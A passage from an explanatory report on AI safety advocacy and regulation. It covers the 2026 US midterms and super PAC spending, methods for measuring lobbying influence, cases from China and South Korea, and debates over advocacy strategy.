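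The new majorities can block bills more easily than pass them. A Democratic House is unlikely to approve another ban on state AI laws, so the states are safer from Congress than they have been since early 2025. They remain exposed to lawsuits and funding conditions, which do not need a vote. Democrats will also be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Investigations can uncover incidents that companies have not reported, though they cannot create legal duties.

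A frontier law would need a bargain that Trump could accept. He and the companies want relief from state laws, and many Democrats would now rather keep those laws than exchange them for a weak federal one. In terms of the earlier veto-player example, there may be no bill that both sides prefer to the status quo. But each additional state law gives companies more to gain from a single federal standard. They may then accept audits or emergency powers that they would have fought in 2024, and ask the president to sign.

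Divisions among Democrats could also use up time. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers. Some new members have their own plans. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal transparency rules with independently verified safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. Kingdon warned that a window can close because nobody settles on one proposal, and that could happen here.

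Republicans and Democrats already cooperate on some AI policy. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three co-chairs. House leaders of both parties also supported using the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December, to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Those restrictions would be binding, but they would not govern how American developers test their models.

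At the 1 December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. States may act sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session.

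## How much difference does advocacy itself make?

Many of the groups that supported SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, also supported SB 53, which he signed a year later, so their support alone can't explain either result. To find out whether advocates changed a law, a researcher has to estimate what the government would have done without them, which nobody can observe.

### Three ways to measure influence

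Political scientists mostly use three methods to measure advocacy groups' influence, which Andreas Dür compared in a 2008 article on lobbying in the European Union. They can compare what each group said it wanted with the final text. They can trace a decision through drafts, emails, minutes and interviews to find out when and why officials changed their minds. Or they can ask the people involved who influenced the outcome.

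The methods can give different results. Suppose a government is writing a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents. A campaign group asks for a deadline of 3 days, and a trade association asks for 30. The final deadline is 5 days, which is 2 days from the campaigners' request and 25 from the association's, so the campaigners look like the winners.

But the ministry wrote its first draft before it met the campaigners or the association, and it set the deadline at 2 days because an older law on cyberattacks used the same figure. The deadline was then extended to 5 days, closer to what the association wanted. The campaigners may have changed nothing, or they may have prevented an extension to 10 or 20 days, an influence that the text wouldn't show.

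A researcher who traced the decision would find the first draft, and perhaps a note of the meeting at which the association explained why 2 days was too short. Tracing a single law this way takes months, and the decisive conversation may have been an unrecorded phone call. Asking the participants is quicker, but they have reasons to distort their answers. The minister would like people to think she listened to the public, the campaigners want their donors to think so too, and the association may prefer not to mention its success.

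Groups also adjust their requests to what they expect to get. One may ask for a 1-day deadline hoping to get 3 days, while another asks only for what is already likely to pass and so appears to win every time. When several groups want the same thing, readers can't tell from the final text which of them obtained it. *Time* reported in 2023 that changes OpenAI had proposed to EU officials later appeared in Parliament's version of the AI Act, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes.

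### What the studies found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven said officials defer to companies because of their status, and seven mentioned the media. The experts worried most that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others.

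These figures are counts of how many people mentioned a channel, so they don't measure how much any channel changed policy. The researchers were also asking about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and this may have prompted people to think of examples. But agenda-setting happens early, when few written records exist, so interviews may be the only way to detect it.

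Public comments leave a much better record. US agencies planning a regulation usually have to invite comments from the public and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing very short submissions (about 80% of them from individuals) and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

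Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies overwhelmed regulators with technical evidence. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

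A company can still persuade without citations, for instance by describing its own systems, which outsiders can't inspect. It can also lobby in private or testify to Congress. The researchers measured what commenters supplied and did not test whether it changed a rule. Earlier research they review found that agencies do respond to comments, but that businesses have had disproportionate influence on final rules and mass campaigns of near-identical letters have had little measurable effect. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

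Campaigners have done better in some disputes over particular AI systems. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or oversee AI. They drew the cases from an incident database, earlier research and news reports. Five factors recurred in the cases that gained momentum:

- people could see the harm and trace it to somebody's decision;
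- a coalition kept the case in public view;
- the institution could give way at a reasonable cost, usually because it had an alternative;
- a court or regulator could enforce the result;
- the challengers framed the problem in a way that suited the remedy they wanted.

British students had most of these in 2020, when an algorithm set their A-level grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. The harm was personal, the government was plainly responsible, and teachers' assessments could replace the algorithm. The government withdrew the algorithm within days of publishing the results.

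Pi and colleagues argue that having more of one factor does not make up for lacking another. They compare two campaigns, both with active coalitions and well-documented harm. Authors whose books Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries could sue in an American court under copyright law, and they won a $1.5 billion settlement. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. It has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in Europe, and more publicity would not have given the authorities a way to collect.

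The factor that matters most can also change during a campaign, as it did in Idaho from traceable harm at the start of a case to enforcement at the end. People with disabilities there challenged a formula that had cut their Medicaid budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued instead that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they obtained a promise that the state would replace the formula, but nine years later the state had still not fully carried it out.

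The 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training is among the failures. It had famous signatories and wide publicity, but the harm it warned of had not yet happened, and its demand went against the commercial direction of the whole industry. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners in this position first gather evidence and win procedural safeguards. SB 53's disclosure and incident-reporting requirements fit that advice fairly well.

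The researchers identified the five factors after they knew how the cases had developed, and they chose cases that had attracted attention. Their work is therefore better at suggesting explanations than at estimating how much a coalition improves the chance of success. Most of the cases also concern a single system rather than a new law. One exception is the US Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Survivors and public interest groups had campaigned for it, but Senator Ted Cruz and First Lady Melania Trump also wanted it, so its passage can't be attributed to the campaigners alone.

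### Binding rules without a strong campaign

China adopted binding rules on generative AI before the EU or any American state, without an independent campaign for them. The Communist Party leaves little room for such campaigns. China's internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, and the final measures took effect that August. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep it from producing content that threatens state power or national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

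The state had an obvious interest of its own in regulating chatbots, because it already controlled what people could publish online and a chatbot could produce forbidden material on request. Few others had the power to block its rules.

Outsiders may still have affected the text. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, whereas the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve it. The final version also exempts systems not available to the public. Chinese companies and legal scholars had criticised the draft, but the changes may also reflect the government's desire for its AI industry to catch up with America's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), describes scholars, think tanks and companies competing to shape such rules. Public anger can matter too. After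 a magazine investigation in 2020 described how delivery apps pushed couriers to take dangerous risks, the government included protections for such workers in its rules on recommendation algorithms.

South Korea is a less extreme case because it is a democracy with active campaign groups. In December 2024 its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, during the crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law. The Act merged 19 bills, and much of it promotes the industry, for example by providing a legal basis for supporting data centres and training. The government wanted that support in place, and companies wanted to know what the rules would be.

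Korean civil society groups asked for a stricter law that banned some uses of AI and gave people harmed by it better remedies, but they got neither. They and the National Human Rights Commission also opposed a clause in an earlier draft under which the government would permit AI products first and regulate them later. Advocacy may explain why the Act omits that clause, but it does not explain why South Korea wanted an AI law.

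These two cases make it harder to credit campaigners with a law just because they asked for one. A government may regulate AI to control information, attract investment or keep its market from splitting into regions with different rules. Advocacy is more likely to have mattered when a law includes a duty the government had little reason of its own to want, such as the Illinois audits, or a clause ministers had resisted. Even then, a researcher has to rule out the influence of other supporters.

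State interest seems to produce fewer duties for the companies that build the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places without a leading developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and governments were mostly extending what their regulators already did. But governments also had little power over foreign developers, and the study did not measure advocacy, so its results cannot show that stronger campaigns would have produced stronger duties.

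### Drafting text before a crisis

Advocates can prepare proposals before a crisis, even though they can't choose when one happens. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a newsletter article on AI governance by gabsherm, gives three American examples. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal based on work done months before the worst of the crisis. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support went into the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. A federal commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers got into government networks through a software update. Congress drew on those recommendations for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks.

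The article acknowledges that all three texts came from people inside government or close to it. An outside group can write an equally good draft and still have nobody to introduce it. Writing the draft also doesn't guarantee control over the result. Congressional leaders added oversight and limits on executives' pay to the Treasury's bank rescue bill, and the House still rejected it at first.

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group founded in 2023, tried to prepare in this way. It wrote a model bill that would require a licence for advanced AI, provide for independent auditors, change liability rules and give the government emergency powers. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years. By the centre's own account, three offices accepted edits that strengthened their bills. The centre closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

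Its former staff disagree with some of their funders about why. They admit that the centre hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding team members early. But they also think that funders set too high a standard for advocacy, partly because a clumsy campaign can make a neutral subject partisan. They estimated that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and that advocacy received less than 3% of spending on AI safety. These figures may be right, but the staff had just lost their funding and had an interest in showing that advocacy was neglected.

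A year after the centre closed, the FRONTIER Act proposed outside audits and emergency orders, both of which were in the centre's model bill. Congressional staff may have remembered the centre's proposals, but audits and emergency powers are also common in other industries, so the sponsors could easily have arrived at them on their own. Only drafts and interviews could show whether the centre influenced the Act.

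### Did advocates ask for too much too early?

Some sympathetic critics think the problem was bad timing. Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the political opening ChatGPT created was too small for what safety advocates demanded. They wanted restrictions on dangers that mostly did not exist yet, so they had to justify them with frightening scenarios, and they lost credibility when evidence suggested that current models gave only limited help with biological weapons. Companies would feel the costs immediately, while the public would notice no benefit for years.

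He also thought the advocates had gained unhelpful allies and made lasting enemies. SB 1047 failed, but its opponents learned how to work together while fighting it. In his view, advocates should have concentrated on building and protecting government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which meet less resistance and whose advice would carry weight at the next opportunity to make policy. He accepted that his argument was weaker if AI could become very dangerous without smaller accidents happening first.

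People who want more advocacy reply that waiting is also risky. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, there may be few chances left to pass rules. Politicians will take sides on AI whether or not safety groups talk to them, and companies will keep lobbying. The former director of the Center for AI Policy thinks more research would add little, because the case for some regulation is already strong and the main obstacle is political. These critics still agree with part of Leicht's diagnosis, and some think it was a mistake to encourage Biden's executive order without first finding Republicans who would defend it.

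Later events partly support both sides. Trump revoked the order, as Leicht had feared, but the American institute survived under another name. In Britain, the institute's warning helped draw the prime minister's attention to AI in 2026. Leicht was less accurate about SB 1047. He expected its opponents to be more effective next time, but the veto led to an expert report, the report helped SB 53, and New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53. An early defeat can evidently produce material that later bills use. But SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047, which supports Leicht's view that the first attempt was too ambitious.

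Leicht's later essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, discusses the methods that worked in 2023, when politicians knew little about AI and welcomed experts, who could add their own warnings to their explanations. Rishi Sunak's meetings with safety advocates were the most prominent example. Politicians later formed their own opinions and could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Advocates now needed voters who cared, a party that had adopted their cause, or demands modest enough to pass without a fight, and Leicht thought they had none of these.

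He also warned against seeking quick wins through state bills or alliances with opponents of data centres. States have since passed the only American laws that bind frontier developers, so his advice on state bills looks doubtful. His advice on alliances is harder to judge, because data centres gave politicians a reason to criticise AI companies but didn't create much demand for audits.

Access and public pressure can support each other. Officials may listen to experts more carefully if voters are angry, and angry voters need someone who can turn their complaints into legal text. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends that different groups divide the work. Some should try to raise political interest, some should look for measures that also serve a government's other goals, such as better preparation for cyberattacks, and some should write rules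 for when politicians are more willing to adopt them. This approach suits a movement with many organisations better than a small one that has to choose between these tasks.

### Allies in both parties

By 2026, advocates found conservative allies much more easily. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes an open letter to Trump organised by the conservative group Humans First. The signatories asked him to require safety tests of frontier models before release. They compared AI with nuclear material and aircraft, which the government does not let companies certify on their own. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, and dozens of pastors and local activists. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute also signed.

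Trump did not issue such an order in 2026. His June order and the September accord were both voluntary. The letter may still help Republicans who want to support a bill without seeming to side with Democrats, but a bill would also need votes from people Bannon does not influence.

Cross-party support matters most for a law's survival, because control of the government will change. Winning that support usually requires concessions in the text. In the state laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied, sponsors kept both parties on board partly by avoiding the most divisive questions. Leicht similarly warns that renaming the same proposals, for example as "AI security", will not convince Republicans, and that advocates have to give something up. For groups worried about catastrophe, an obvious thing to give up is the wider programme on discrimination and labour, but the groups that care most about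 those subjects would then have less reason to help.

### What the election money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules, and Public First wanted stricter ones. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals from just after the election.

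| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the investor Marc Andreessen | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, other AI safety supporters |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Other totals measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies and a few executives and investors gave to political groups, but the groups had not necessarily spent it. Committees also pass money to one another, so adding up every committee's payments would count some of it twice. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out roughly $52 million by mid-October, $47 million of it to other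 committees. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred a nonprofit linked to Public First from using the company's $40 million gift on elections.

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. Sledge found that, as of late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million in one New York race.

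The June Democratic primary in which Alex Bores ran for the US House was the best test of what the money could do. Bores, a state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost. Attacks may work better than praise, or he may have been the weaker candidate, and a single race can't separate these explanations.

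Leading the Future may have wanted to frighten other legislators more than to defeat Bores. The crypto industry had set a precedent in 2024, when its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and the next Congress passed a law that the industry wanted. But Bores's defeat did not deter every legislator. Illinois enacted its audit requirement two weeks afterward, and the FRONTIER Act appeared in Congress later in July. Other legislators may have quietly dropped their plans, which a list of bills would not show.

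The contest also hurt the winner, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Both networks then largely stayed out of general-election races, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. One exception was South Carolina, where two industry-backed committees spent a combined $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

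The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters in 2026 were angry about prices and the war in Iran, so the results don't necessarily mean that voters punished AI money. Brown's career suggests how much the national mood matters. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, the crypto industry spent $64 million against him when he ran again in 2026, considerably more than the first time, and he won. Public First's results followed a similar pattern, since the Democrats it backed did better than the Republicans it backed.

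*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) opens with two advertisements. One praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and the other called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". If the other advertisements resembled these, few would have taught voters anything about AI policy. The donors presumably hoped the candidates would be sympathetic to them later, but that may not always happen. McAdams has since called for federal guardrails. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

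Blocking a federal bill is easier than passing one, as NDTV Profit points out, so opponents of regulation need fewer allies than supporters do. Public First helped elect unusually knowledgeable allies, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. They can write bills, question witnesses and negotiate in committee, but they are only two of the 435 members of the House. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, intends to oppose industry-backed candidates.
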